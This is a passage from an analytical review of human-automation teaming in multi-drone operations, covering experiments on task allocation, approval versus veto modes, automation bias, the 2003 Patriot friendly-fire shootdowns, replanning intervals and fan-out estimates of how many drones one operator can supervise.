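"No significant difference" is a weak finding with ten people in each group. Under constant orders, operators with fixed weights found 72% of the targets and the others found 84% or 87%. The test, which combined both missions, gave a p-value of 0.165, so the gap could easily be chance, but it could also be real. Operators who could select one quantity did significantly better than those with fixed weights on the thesis's measure of how quickly they found targets.

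Control over the weights seemed to improve operators' situational awareness. The command centre sent questions about the mission and intelligence about unknown targets, and operators with adjustable weights were better at using the intelligence to reclassify targets. Those who could select any combination also answered the most questions correctly. Clare and colleagues think that setting goals kept people more involved in the mission. Utilisation did not differ significantly between the groups, although the researchers had worried that an extra control would mean extra work.

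A fault in the interface makes some of these results harder to interpret. During the ban on destroying targets, operators with fixed weights could not stop the planner from creating strike tasks. They had to cancel each request, which changed the target's label from hostile to unknown. All ten did this at least once, and many never changed the labels back. Clare therefore excluded their strike results from the mission with changing orders. The requests may also have slowed their replies, because their largest delay, at four minutes, fell within the ban. But they also reclassified fewer targets under constant orders, when there was no ban, so the fault cannot explain the whole difference. Clare also ran more than a dozen tests, and one or two could appear significant by chance. This is less of a concern for the result on reclassified targets (p = 0.006) than for the one on questions (p = 0.046).

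Three operators destroyed a hostile target during the ban, all from the group of ten who could select only one quantity. Three cases are too few to blame the interface with any confidence, since three errors spread at random over 30 people would all fall in the same group about 9% of the time. But the interface could plausibly have contributed, because more changes to the weights gave operators more chances to make a mistake. Those who could select only one quantity had to give up the previous concern to address a new one, so they changed the weights 28 times per mission on average, compared with 12 for those who could combine quantities.

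All three groups found more targets under changing orders, and the group with fixed weights improved the most, from 72% to 90%. This could mean that clear and frequent instructions from higher command help at least as much as control over the formula. However, the changing orders began by telling everyone to search, while the constant orders only told them to track and destroy what they found. Clare and colleagues could not tell whether the new orders guided people or merely reminded them of their goals.

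Operators who could combine quantities rated their own performance and confidence highest, though the overall results did not support a ranking. One still complained of having to "trick it into doing things".

### When operators and the formula want different things

Clare and colleagues also discuss an earlier experiment by Forest and colleagues, in which six people planned missions for several drones in advance. Depending on the interface, participants could use sliders to change the weights of five factors: target value, risk, share of missiles used, distance and time. They were told to get as much target value as possible in as little time as possible. By those two measures, an interface that did not let people change the weights produced the best plans. Yet the participants preferred the interface that gave them the most control, and trusted its plans more.

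In interviews afterwards, the participants said they had set their own limits on risk and had considered more than value and time. A commander might prefer a slower plan that keeps drones away from air defences, but that plan scores low if the experimenter counts only value and time. With six participants and no agreed measure of risk, the experiment cannot show whether people made the plans worse.

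The same doubt applies to any comparison of this kind. If the experimenters judge the plans with the formula that the software optimises, a person who changes the software's plan can only lower its score, as long as the software works properly. OPS-USERS was a fairer test because the experimenters counted the targets that the vehicles found, which the planner could not calculate in advance.

### Assigning drones by hand

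In both versions of OPS-USERS, software decided which vehicle did which task. Ramchurn, Fischer and colleagues tested that decision directly in *A Study of Human-Agent Collaboration for Multi-UAV Task Allocation in Dynamic Environments* (2015). Forty participants worked in pairs with six simulated drones in a disaster area. One person in each pair planned the mission on a map, while the other watched the camera images and labelled targets. Each pair had up to ten minutes to find 20 hidden targets and was given some hints about where people had reported casualties.

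Every pair chose its own tasks, which were points to visit or areas to scan. In the manual condition, the pair also assigned each drone to a task with mouse clicks. In the mixed condition, an algorithm called max-sum proposed the assignments and the pair could change them. Each pair completed both conditions twice, once with all six drones working and once with three drones failing one by one at unexpected moments.

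Max-sum represents the problem as a network in which a link connects each drone to every task it could do. The drones and a base station, which does the calculations for the tasks, then exchange numbers along these links. The number from a task to a drone estimates how good the overall plan could be, as far as that part of the network is concerned, for each choice the drone might make. Each drone adds up the numbers it receives and picks the choice with the highest sum:

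xᵢ* = the xᵢ in Dᵢ that maximises Σⱼ rⱼ→ᵢ(xᵢ)

Dᵢ is the set of tasks open to drone i, and rⱼ→ᵢ(xᵢ) is the number from task j for the choice xᵢ. The sum is the highest total score possible with that choice if the network has no loops, and an approximation of that score otherwise.

This structure makes it easy to add a fixed assignment. If the operator sends drone i to task j, the software reduces Dᵢ to that one task and deletes the drone's links to all others. The exchange then restarts, and the other drones plan around the operator's choice. In the three-drone example, fixing C to P removes C's links to Q and R. Some participants disliked the resulting changes to the other drones' assignments and then reassigned those drones by hand too.

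Who assigned the drones made no significant difference to the number of targets found (p = 0.642), but pairs did much less work with max-sum. When drones failed, pairs needed 32 fewer mouse clicks on average with it. They made about 5 manual assignments per run with max-sum and about 25 without it.

Ramchurn and colleagues also conclude that the algorithm reduced workload and improved performance when drones failed. Their results support this only in part. With failing drones, pairs completed 5.9 tasks on average in the mixed condition and 2.6 in the manual one, but the difference was significant only for point tasks. Results in the mixed condition also varied widely (the standard deviation was 8.1), so a few very productive pairs may account for much of the average.

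On a standard workload questionnaire, the planners' scores were:

| | Manual assignment | Assignment with max-sum |
|---|---|---|
| All six drones working | 28.9 | 35.2 |
| Three drones failing | 31.0 | 29.9 |

The largest difference is in the top row, where the max-sum algorithm made the work feel harder. When nothing went wrong, people could easily assign six drones themselves, and the algorithm gave them an extra plan to check. One participant said "I would watch the next allocation from the corner of my eye". When drones failed, the algorithm's advantage was only about one point. It would probably be larger with 20 or 30 drones, which nobody can assign quickly by hand, but the experiment did not test that.

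Pairs found fewer targets when drones failed, but the failures may not explain all of the loss. With each method, pairs did the run without failures first, and their performance declined over the session, apparently from fatigue. The comparison between manual assignment and max-sum is more reliable, because half of the pairs began with each method.

The interviews best show what information people had that the algorithm lacked. Participants complained that it ignored their priorities and sent drones over ground they had already searched. Some sent two drones to an important area so that if one failed, the algorithm could give its task to the other. Others wanted to specify in advance what should happen if a particular drone dropped out. Ramchurn and colleagues conclude that people should be able to influence the kind of plan the software produces before it computes one, so that they do not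 have to repair each plan afterwards.

Clare's thesis describes a similar result for matching Tomahawk missiles to missions. People who could rank the planner's criteria did no better than people who used a more manual method, but they needed significantly fewer steps. In both cases the software mainly saved effort, which could still matter a great deal if operators used the saved time well. In the drone experiment, planners used some of that time to help their partners label targets.

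### Trained military operators and newer software

Nearly all of these participants were civilians. None of the nine OPS-USERS collaborators had military experience, and the participants who did tended to have negative attitudes towards unmanned vehicles. Soldiers might therefore cooperate less with an allocator, although Clare and colleagues report that an earlier experiment with OPS-USERS found no difference in performance or workload between people with and without military experience.

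The closest recent evidence from trained personnel comes from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments, which cover air operations in general, not only drones. The July 2025 round tested the choice of which available weapon system to use against an identified target, a decision much like assignment. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the software made recommendations in under ten seconds, produced 30 times as many options as teams without it, and was about as accurate as people.

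Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, who took part, gave a more cautious account in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He said the software produced ten options in about eight seconds and the operators produced three in 16 minutes, a much smaller ratio than the official one. Some of the software's options were not viable. For example, Claude said it might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without taking cloud into account. The older experiments showed the same weakness, in that the planner had no number for something a trained person would think of. Once somebody notices this problem, it is fairly easy to fix by adding the weather to the data.

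The next round, in September 2025, involved American, Canadian and British operators and required complete courses of action. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that the best software produced plans in less than a minute, and that 97% of them were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and only 48% of their plans met the same standard. This appears to contradict the idea that people improve plans.

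But the experiment's director gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately put people under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing material, and the people forgot parts of it. The company behind the best tool had reformatted all the data beforehand so its software could use it. None of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

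The 97% is also for the best of several tools, while the 48% is for people in general. OPS-USERS had the opposite bias, because it compared the best third of its participants with a single planner. The 97% describes the software's own plans, so it doesn't show whether human review would have made them better or worse. One participant, Lt. Ashley Nguyen, told Henley that some of the outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point, which suggests that they could still be improved.

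Later rounds suggest similar effects on speed and workload. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) quotes the same director as saying that early trends from a larger experiment in May 2026 again showed much faster decisions, with the analysis still under way. After another round ended in September, the Air Force Research Laboratory's lead for the series said that well-designed teams of people and software can free up operators' mental capacity (Edwards, 2026, *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*). Faster decisions are valuable in themselves, but they do not show which decisions people improve.

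Recent research on drones has also tried the reverse, with software advising the person. In *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025), a program recommended the operator's next action. By their own estimates, participants could manage slightly more drones with the advice (7.5) than without it (6.8).

The older experiments also need repeating because planning software has changed. The strongest result in favour of people came from an experiment whose planner had no information about where a target might hide. Software such as *UAV-SwarmAgent* now chooses places to inspect, a job that the OPS-USERS collaborators did well. Its developers have yet to run their planned user study of planning time, workload and error detection. Until somebody runs such a study with trained operators, it is hard to say how much of the 50% advantage would remain.

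### Results for each of the eight decisions

The experiments give a reasonable basis for dividing two or three of the eight decisions and very little for the others:

| Decision | Who made it in the experiments | Effect of human participation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Goal | The experimenters | Untested. More frequent orders went with more targets found, but those orders also put searching first |
| 2. Tasks | Software and people in OPS-USERS, people in the max-sum experiment | More targets found, though only for cooperative operators working with a short-sighted planner |
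| 3. Priorities | Designers or operators | Better awareness and no proven gain in overall performance. Errors occurred when operators could select only one priority |
| 4. Assignment | Software, or people by hand | No measurable gain with six drones and much more clicking. People can still notice factors that the scores leave out |
| 5. Schedule | Mostly software | No measurable gain in tracking. Nobody compared human and automatic refuelling schedules |
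| 6. Routes | Software, with optional waypoints from people | No separate test |
| 7. Identification | People, in every condition | No comparison with software |
| 8. Use of a weapon | People, in every condition | No comparison with software, and no change in the number of targets destroyed when operators also edited the plans |

In the valley mission, this would favour an operator who adds and removes tasks and leaves most assignments to the allocator. If the operator knows that vehicles sometimes use a farm track missing from the map, adding a search task there would probably help more than spending half an hour reassigning drones.

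The gaps in evidence about identification and weapons are partly due to how the simulations were designed. In Clare's experiment, the sensors never missed a target in view or raised a false alarm, and in the max-sum experiment, a blue icon marked each target as soon as a drone flew over it. Neither experiment could show how often an operator would mistake a tractor for an army truck, or whether software would make that mistake more often.

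## Approval, veto and the pace of replanning

An operator who lets the allocator assign drones still has to approve its plans or veto the bad ones in time. Researchers have compared approval and veto modes since at least 2002 but have not agreed on which is better. Much seems to depend on how often new plans arrive, how long each takes to check, and what else the operator has to do.

### What happens when the operator is busy

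Suppose the operator in the valley spends half the time on 40-second jobs, such as studying a camera image, and always finishes one job before looking at anything else. Checking a new plan takes 15 seconds. Half of all new plans then arrive during a job, with an average of 20 seconds left.

In approval mode, a plan waits an average of 10 seconds for the operator's attention (0 seconds if the operator is free, 20 if busy), and the check takes another 15 seconds. In veto mode with a 30-second window, the operator must start the check within the first 15 seconds to finish in time. If the plan arrives while the operator is busy with another job, the chance of starting in time is only 15 in 40.

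| | Approval mode | Veto mode, 30-second window |
|---|---|---|
| Plans fully checked before they take effect | 100% | 69% |
| Average time before a good plan takes effect | 25 seconds | 30 seconds |
| If the operator's link drops | The old plan continues | The new plan takes effect |

In this example, approval mode is safer and slightly faster. A 55-second veto window would give the operator time to check every plan, but even a good plan would then take 55 seconds to start unless the operator could accept it early.

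Veto mode becomes more attractive as the operator's workload grows. If plans arrive faster than the operator can check them, approval mode creates a queue and the delay keeps growing. Veto mode holds the delay at 30 seconds but lets more and more plans through unchecked. Whether late plans or unchecked plans are worse depends on the mission.

### Experiments with conflicting results

In 2002, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper published an experiment in which people supervised up to four simulated drones under manual control, approval or veto. According to *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, approval gave the best performance, the best situational awareness and the most trust. When the software was less reliable, people trusted it less as the number of drones grew, but their trust improved when they took an active part in planning and carrying out decisions.

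Two papers with Cummings as first author disagree about a 2004 follow-up by Ruff and colleagues. *Automation Architecture* counts it as further evidence for approval, but *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, by Cummings and Mitchell, reports that it found no difference. One clear result therefore supports approval, and the follow-up may be a second.

Cummings and Mitchell's own experiment went the other way. Twelve people, a mixture of students, officer cadets and serving military personnel, each supervised four simulated drones with orders to strike a list of air-defence targets on a timetable. The drones flew themselves. The researchers built four versions of the scheduling display and gave each version to three people:

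| Version | What the software did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| Table | Listed the times as text | Armed and fired every weapon |
| Timeline | Showed the same times as coloured bars | Armed and fired every weapon |
| Timeline with advice | Also highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested moving a strike | Took or ignored the advice, and armed and fired every weapon |
| Timeline with veto | Armed and fired by itself when its rules allowed | Could stop each action for up to 30 seconds beforehand |

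Everyone flew one mission with 7 unexpected events and one with 13, some of them in clusters of two or three within a minute. With 7 events, the four groups did equally well. With 13, the people who received advice scored significantly worse than the other three groups, which did not differ from one another.

*Automation Architecture* cites work by Cummings and Mitchell for the view that veto mode can improve scheduling performance. This experiment gives that view only narrow support, because veto mode did better than the version closest to approval but no better than a plain table of times.

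It is also doubtful that approval itself caused the poor result. When the mission got busy, the people with advice seem to have asked superiors to postpone strikes more often than the others did (p = 0.065). Requests made 15 minutes ahead nearly always succeeded, while those made at the last moment never did. The display highlighted a possible bottleneck 15 minutes away just as strongly as one 5 minutes away, although the distant one was much less likely to happen. Under pressure, people treated both as equally certain and spent their time rearranging future plans while current tasks went wrong. They might have done much better with an approval step but without that forecast.

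Other differences could explain why the two teams disagree. Cummings and Mitchell point out that Ruff and colleagues used a single level of automation for flight, navigation and mission management together, so nobody can tell which loop benefited from approval. In their own later experiment, they varied only the level for mission management. Workload probably matters too, because their results differed between modes only when events came quickly. With three people per version, one unusually good or bad operator could shift a whole group's results.

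Neither experiment shows that people in approval mode check what they approve. An operator who accepts every proposal gets the same plans as one who never uses a veto, but gets them later. *Automation Architecture* also reviews the work of Dunlap (2006), who developed a system in which armed drones proposed targets and routes, and the operator could accept a proposal, reject it or submit another. In trials with four, six and eight drones, the operators "had become attenuated to automatically accepting the usually correct proposals", and at higher levels of automation the drones attacked more things that were not targets. The final design limited the operator to four drones.

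### Automation bias

Automation bias is accepting a computer's recommendation without adequate checking. Cummings and Mitchell thought their veto group showed it. Sometimes a chat message removed a target from the list, and the operator had to keep the drones from attacking it. Across the experiment, operators destroyed eight such targets by mistake, seven of them in the busier missions. The veto group made more of these mistakes than the groups with the timeline or the advice, even though it did best on questions about what was currently happening.

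However, the difference between the groups was not significant. The plain-table group also made more mistakes than the two middle groups, even though its members fired every weapon themselves and had no automatic action to trust too much. A missed chat message could explain the errors in both groups. Dunlap's observation is better evidence of automation bias than this result.

The bias can arise without laziness, because checking rarely changes anything when nearly every proposal is good, and a busy operator has other uses for the time. The problem will probably grow as software improves. If 97% of plans are viable, as with the best tool in the US Air Force's DASH experiments, an operator reviewing 100 of them at 15 seconds each would spend 25 minutes finding three bad ones. A complete course of action takes far longer than 15 seconds to check. The published DASH figures do not include how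 often officers accepted a bad plan, which is what a commander choosing between approval and veto would most want to know.

### The two Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-known operational example is the US Army's Patriot air defence system, which fires missiles at aircraft and incoming missiles. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes its two modes, a semi-automatic one that works by approval and an automatic one that works by veto. Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s.

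During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missiles destroyed a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. *Automation Architecture* misdates both cases to 2004. It presents them as failures of veto mode in which operators had approximately 15 seconds to stop a launch, but the official findings support only part of that account.

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March (23 March local time). According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. They sent an electronic identification request but got no answer, because the Tornado's transponder had a fault that the aircrew did not know about. The Patriot crew then launched a missile, believing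 they were acting in self-defence.

The inquiry says the crew had "about one minute to decide", four times the 15 seconds. The shorter figure may describe a different kind of engagement, but it appears in neither the British summary nor the American one, the Defense Science Board's *Patriot System Performance* (2005). The British account also says the crew launched the missile, which sounds more like approval than a missed veto. But Hawley attributes the accident to the use of automatic mode, and the Defense Science Board called the operating procedure "largely automatic". The public record doesn't settle whether the crew approved the launch against the Tornado or failed to veto it.

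A longer wait before firing would probably have saved the Tornado. The inquiry concluded that the aircraft's path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified it. Waiting can therefore help even if the operator learns nothing, as long as the software keeps receiving new data. But a crew facing a real anti-radiation missile might not survive the wait.

The crew also lacked the information that would have made them suspicious. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio relay. They had not loaded one of the two sets of identification codes, and the software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad. They had followed their rules, and US Central Command found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in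 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

There are two accounts of how the F/A-18 was shot down near Karbala on 2 April. Hawley writes that commanders had by then left the software in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that somebody could take a second look before anything fired. Radar interference then produced a false track of a ballistic missile. A battalion-level officer ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that they should prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first launcher to become ready fired. The seeker on the missile it fired found the aircraft while searching for the nonexistent ballistic missile.

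In the other account, people ordered the launch. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that Central Command found two batteries and a command centre had each mistaken the aircraft for a missile. Each one's report made the other two more confident, and the centre then ordered two missiles to be fired. If that is right, three separate checks failed because the people making them reinforced each other's mistake.

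Hawley's version would be a particularly useful warning for designers of drone groups. The standby setting served as an improvised approval step, but cancelling it also approved whatever the software had waiting. The same thing could happen in a drone system if an operator pauses the group, the allocator keeps producing plans, and the "resume" button puts the latest plan into effect at once. A safer design would have the operator approve the waiting plan separately.

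### Training and the rarity of real targets

The official reports agree much more about training and displays than about modes. The British inquiry found that the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had taught them to recognise general threats rather than false alarms. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing, according to which control officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and some of their skills at tracking aircraft had "atrophied". The Defense Science Board judged the displays, software and procedures poorly suited to conditions in Iraq.

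Hawley (2007) reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that earlier operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft. The developers did not fully fix this, and the information did not reach the training courses. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions, and an Army board of inquiry criticised training that relied on "rote drills". Crews could therefore pass their evaluations without practising for cases where the software was wrong.

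The procedures were also suited to very different conditions. The Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles in 30 days, while the coalition flew some 41,000 flights. American Patriot units wrongly engaged two aircraft, or about one per 20,000 flights, but they fired on only 11 occasions, so these mistakes made up 18% of their engagements. At one error per 5,000 flights, there would have been about eight such mistakes, nearly as many as there were real missiles.

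(These rates are rough, since some flights never came within range and others passed several batteries.)

If six reconnaissance drones photograph thousands of harmless vehicles for every military one, many of the alerts from even very accurate recognition software will be false. Each alert is therefore less likely to be correct than the software's overall accuracy suggests. An operator who has heard only that the software is "99% accurate" will probably trust its alerts too much.

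### Prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds

Most new plans in a drone mission are far less serious than a missile launch, but they are also far more frequent. The OPS-USERS experiment tested three intervals between prompts, which gave roughly 20, 13 or 5 prompts in a ten-minute mission. Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, found that rapid replanning could raise the operator's workload and make the whole system perform worse.

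The operators also differed in when they accepted the software's prompts. Some ignored them and kept starting new plans of their own, which gave them more work and kept the vehicles from reaching their full capacity. Operators with negative attitudes towards drones tended to do worse. Those with video game experience cooperated more with the software and did better, although that could reflect practice with fast displays as much as willingness to trust a computer.

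Some simple arithmetic shows why the interval matters. The share of an operator's time that reviews take is the length of a review divided by the interval between prompts:

| Interval between prompts | 5-second review | 15-second review | 25-second review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 17% | 50% | 83% |
| 45 seconds | 11% | 33% | 56% |
| 120 seconds | 4% | 12.5% | 21% |

This leaves out everything else the operator does. A common limit for the total is a utilisation of 70%, above which Cummings and Guerlain found that performance fell in a simulation of Tomahawk missile control. If r is the length of a review, d the share of time that other duties take and T the interval between prompts, staying under the limit requires:

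r / T + d ≤ 0.7, or T ≥ r / (0.7 − d)

If each review takes 15 seconds and other duties take 30% of the operator's time, the operator can handle a prompt every 37.5 seconds. If other duties take 50%, prompts have to be at least 75 seconds apart. Of the three intervals in the experiment, only 120 seconds would then be long enough.

The nine operators who consistently reviewed the plans were busy an average of only 44% of the time. If each review had taken 15 seconds, reviews would have used about 32% of their time across the three missions, leaving 12% for identifying targets, adding searches and answering messages. They probably reviewed most plans faster than that. It is hard to know whether they read the plans quickly or only glanced at them, though they did change about 30% of the proposals.

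The 70% limit is useful for design, but staying under it doesn't guarantee that an operator can cope, because it is an average and work can come in bursts. Operators in Cummings and Mitchell's busier mission had trouble mainly because events came in clusters. One overloaded operator concentrated on two drones at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to manage all four, left one circling for nearly five minutes, and missed six targets. Both might have coped with the same number of events spread evenly over the half hour. An allocator that detects a cluster could hold back less urgent plans until the cluster has passed.

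### Letting operators set the interval

A follow-up by Maere and Clare (2010), *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, let operators choose how often the software prompted them to replan. Operators started at three different rates, and most changed the setting. More replanning led the vehicles to destroy more targets but track them less well, so the best interval depended on what the commander wanted.

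The 2010 paper reports that people favoured particular intervals whichever rate they started with. Clare et al. (2012), in *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, found that the starting rate did influence operators' choices, and that faster starting rates lowered performance. The findings are compatible if people have favourite settings but move only part of the way from the starting rate towards them. The default setting matters even when the operator is free to change it. A slow default with an obvious button for an immediate new plan seems safer, since an operator can easily ask for a plan but may not have time to turn down the rate during a busy spell.

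### Do explanations, alert thresholds and training help?

Designers often propose that the software explain its recommendations. In the Tornado case, a display that gave the reasons for the classification, such as a steep descent and no transponder reply, might have prompted the crew to consider that the aircraft was friendly and its transponder broken. But an explanation takes time to read, so it helps only if it makes a bad plan quicker to spot. If it lengthens each review from 15 to 25 seconds, an operator who gets a prompt every 30 seconds spends 83% of the time on reviews instead of 50%.

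Cummings and Mitchell's results also suggest caution, because the people whose advisory display gave them more information about the software's forecasts did worst under pressure. The display didn't show how uncertain those forecasts were, so a better version might have helped. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly uses evidence from aviation to argue that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. It recommends a consistent design philosophy, particularly for systems that will receive upgrades, and clear notice to existing users when something departs from it.

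Alert thresholds reduce the number of prompts. The allocator could interrupt the operator only if a new plan scores at least 10% higher than the current one, so nobody would have to review a plan that saves one drone a few metres. The British inquiry similarly concluded that Patriot's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

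A threshold on the total score can hide important changes, though. In the example with three drones, the best plan sent A to Q, B to P and C to R. If B fails, no drone goes to P and the remaining two assignments are worth 14 points. The best new plan moves A from Q to P and scores 15, a gain of 7%, so a 10% threshold would suppress the prompt. The operator would not learn that P had lost its drone, even though P might be the crossing the commander cares about most. The system needs a separate alert whenever a task loses its drone, whatever the change in the score.

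Training has been tried the longest of the three. After 2003 the Army added oversight of Patriot's engagement decisions, included similar incidents in its courses, and taught crews to question the system's classifications. This probably helped, but Hawley reported in 2017 that the courses had not become much longer and that soldiers still left these jobs before they were truly proficient. In tests of new software, mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred, especially when events departed from the script. Hawley gives no error rates, so it is impossible to say how much the changes helped.

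Hawley also doubts that any amount of training can make people good at watching a reliable machine for hours. The general who asked for the Army's study of the accidents described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley considers an automated system with a poorly trained crew to be, in practice, a fully automated one. The Defense Science Board recommended practice on confusing scenarios with surprises, which would at least show commanders how many bad recommendations their crews catch. For drone operators, instructors could insert flawed plans into exercises and count how many get through in each mode.

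### Matching the mode to the cost of a mistake

Cummings and Mitchell suggest not using veto mode for actions such as releasing a weapon, where a mistake could have very serious consequences, and using more automation for passive missions such as reconnaissance. The same distinction can apply within a reconnaissance mission. If the allocator sends a camera drone to the wrong side of the road, the operator can send it back a minute later. If it moves the radio relay, the operator may lose contact with the drones beyond the hills and be unable to correct anything. The allocator could reasonably move the camera drone unless the operator vetoes it, or without consulting the operator at all, but it should move the relay only after the operator agrees.

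This would also reduce the workload. With a prompt every 30 seconds, a ten-minute mission produces 20 plans, and reviewing each for 15 seconds takes half of the operator's time. If only four of the 20 need approval, the reviews take 10%. Most of the remaining risk is then in the rule that sorts the plans. For example, the rule has to give a routine battery change more weight than usual when the drone going home is the relay.

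## How many drones one person can supervise

Every extra drone gives the operator more plans to review, more images to check and more faults to deal with. Researchers use the term "fan-out" for the largest number of robots that one person can control at once. A simple formula gives a first estimate, which is usually too high.

### The fan-out formula

The formula needs two measurements. Neglect time (NT) is how long a drone can go without attention before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then needs to put it right. Suppose each drone in the valley can work alone for 120 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention. While one drone works alone, the operator can help 120 / 30 = 4 others, and then that drone needs attention again. Adding it to the four others gives the fan-out (FO):

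FO = NT / IT + 1 = 120 / 30 + 1 = 5

An operator with five such drones is busy all the time. Keeping the operator busy less than 70% of the time would lower the number of drones to 3.5. The formula also assumes that the drones need help one at a time, but in practice two may need it at once, or the operator may not notice that one needs help.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore added waiting time (WT) to the interaction time. If a drone waits an average of 20 seconds for attention, the estimate becomes:

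FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1 = 120 / 50 + 1 = 3.4

That means three drones in practice. They used their experiment with the four scheduling displays to see how much waiting occurs. In the busier mission, counting the waits lowered the estimated capacity by between 36% in veto mode and 67% with the worst display. By this estimate, the people who received scheduling advice could not properly control the four drones they had.

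Problems that the operator had apparently not noticed caused 63% of waiting time in the quieter mission and 72% in the busier one. The true share may be lower, because the researchers tracked mouse clicks and counted a delay as unnoticed if the operator was doing nothing else, even though the operator might have been thinking about the problem. But typical cases included a drone left circling because its operator had forgotten to fire. A clear alert would probably help more in such cases than a faster way to enter commands.

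Neglect time is also hard to measure. Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, first timed how long simulated robots could run before they got stuck or reached their goal. The results were consistently too high, because users redirected robots early when they saw a dead end ahead. Users also gave the robots short errands because they did not trust them with longer ones. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, therefore separate how long a robot can work alone from how long its operator thinks it can. They found that the two most common fan-out models both overestimate fan-out, and that the error grows with the gap between the two times. If the operator checks each drone after 60 seconds when it could work alone for 120, the fan-out is 3 instead of 5. Experience with a reliable drone could therefore raise the fan-out without any change to the drone.

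Interaction time probably also rises with the size of the group. Olsen and Wood point out that the operator has to look over all the robots to choose the next one, then remember what it was doing. If each additional drone adds 3 seconds to every interaction, the estimate of 5 drones falls to about 4.

### When drones depend on one another

The formula treats drones as independent, so helping one does not affect the others. But in the valley, several drones may rely on the radio relay. If the relay has to move, the operator may also have to move the drones beyond the hills, and would then have three or four problems to handle instead of one.

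Suppose that whenever the operator helps one drone, each of the others needs 10 seconds of adjustment. With three drones, an interaction takes 50 seconds and the formula allows 3.4 drones. With four, it takes 60 seconds and the formula allows only 3, so the operator can supervise at most three drones.

Dependence between drones can also make the operator's work easier. *Enabling Human Interaction with Bio-Inspired Robot Teams* contrasts independent robots, for which the work grows in proportion to their number, with groups that follow a single command. If the operator steers one robot and the others keep formation around it, ten robots take no more steering than five. The workload depends on whether the software or the operator coordinates the group. An allocator that moves the relay and the drones behind it together would save the operator most of the extra work, as long as its plans are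 good.

### The 2007 review

Researchers have also estimated capacity from experiments. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* compared the largest number of vehicles that a person had controlled effectively in each of the earlier studies. The table uses the six-step scale, on which the person approves the decision at step IV, can veto it at step V and has no part in it at step VI.

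| What one person supervised | Navigation | Mission management | Most vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drone navigated by hand | I | I | 1 |
| Drones with an autopilot | IV | I | 2 |
| Drones in the experiments by Ruff and colleagues | IV–V | IV | 4 |
| Armed drones in Dunlap's trials | IV | IV | 4 |
| Armed drones attacking air defences | IV | III–IV | 5 |
| Munitions that search an area for targets | VI | IV–V | 8 |
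| Tomahawk cruise missiles | VI | IV | 12 |
| Aircraft under air traffic control | V | Not applicable | 11 |

The review concludes that one person can supervise about 4 to 5 vehicles when people approve the software's mission decisions and navigation is partly automated, and 8 to 12 with more automation. It links this increase to veto mode in either loop, but its table does not quite support that. The operators with 12 missiles still had approval mode for mission management, and they differed from the operators with four or five drones in having fully automatic navigation. An armed force might therefore be able to assign many more drones to each operator without giving up human approval of the important decisions.

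The vehicles also differed greatly. Missiles and search munitions fly fast and one way, which leaves little time or fuel for a person to do more than choose their goals. A person supervising 12 Tomahawks doesn't have to bring them back, recharge them and relaunch them. The aircraft under air traffic control presumably had pilots on board, who could handle most problems themselves.

Cummings and colleagues give several other reasons for caution. All the studies used simulators, and the reviewers assigned approximate levels of automation to them afterwards. The studies had no common measure of success, and an expert observer usually judged whether performance was acceptable. Nearly all the studies used identical vehicles, and none placed the operator in a larger team, as an armed force would.

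The number of drones one person can manage may also be higher than the number that gives the best performance. The review describes a model that penalised fuel use, missed targets and delays. It predicted that performance would be best with two to four armed drones and much worse beyond about five. *Teammates Instead of Tools* (2022) cites some later studies with less favourable results. In several, three or more vehicles became difficult to manage. In another, operators with four vehicles were above the acceptable workload for most of the mission, even though the vehicles navigated by themselves in a benign setting.

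### Control by task instead of by vehicle

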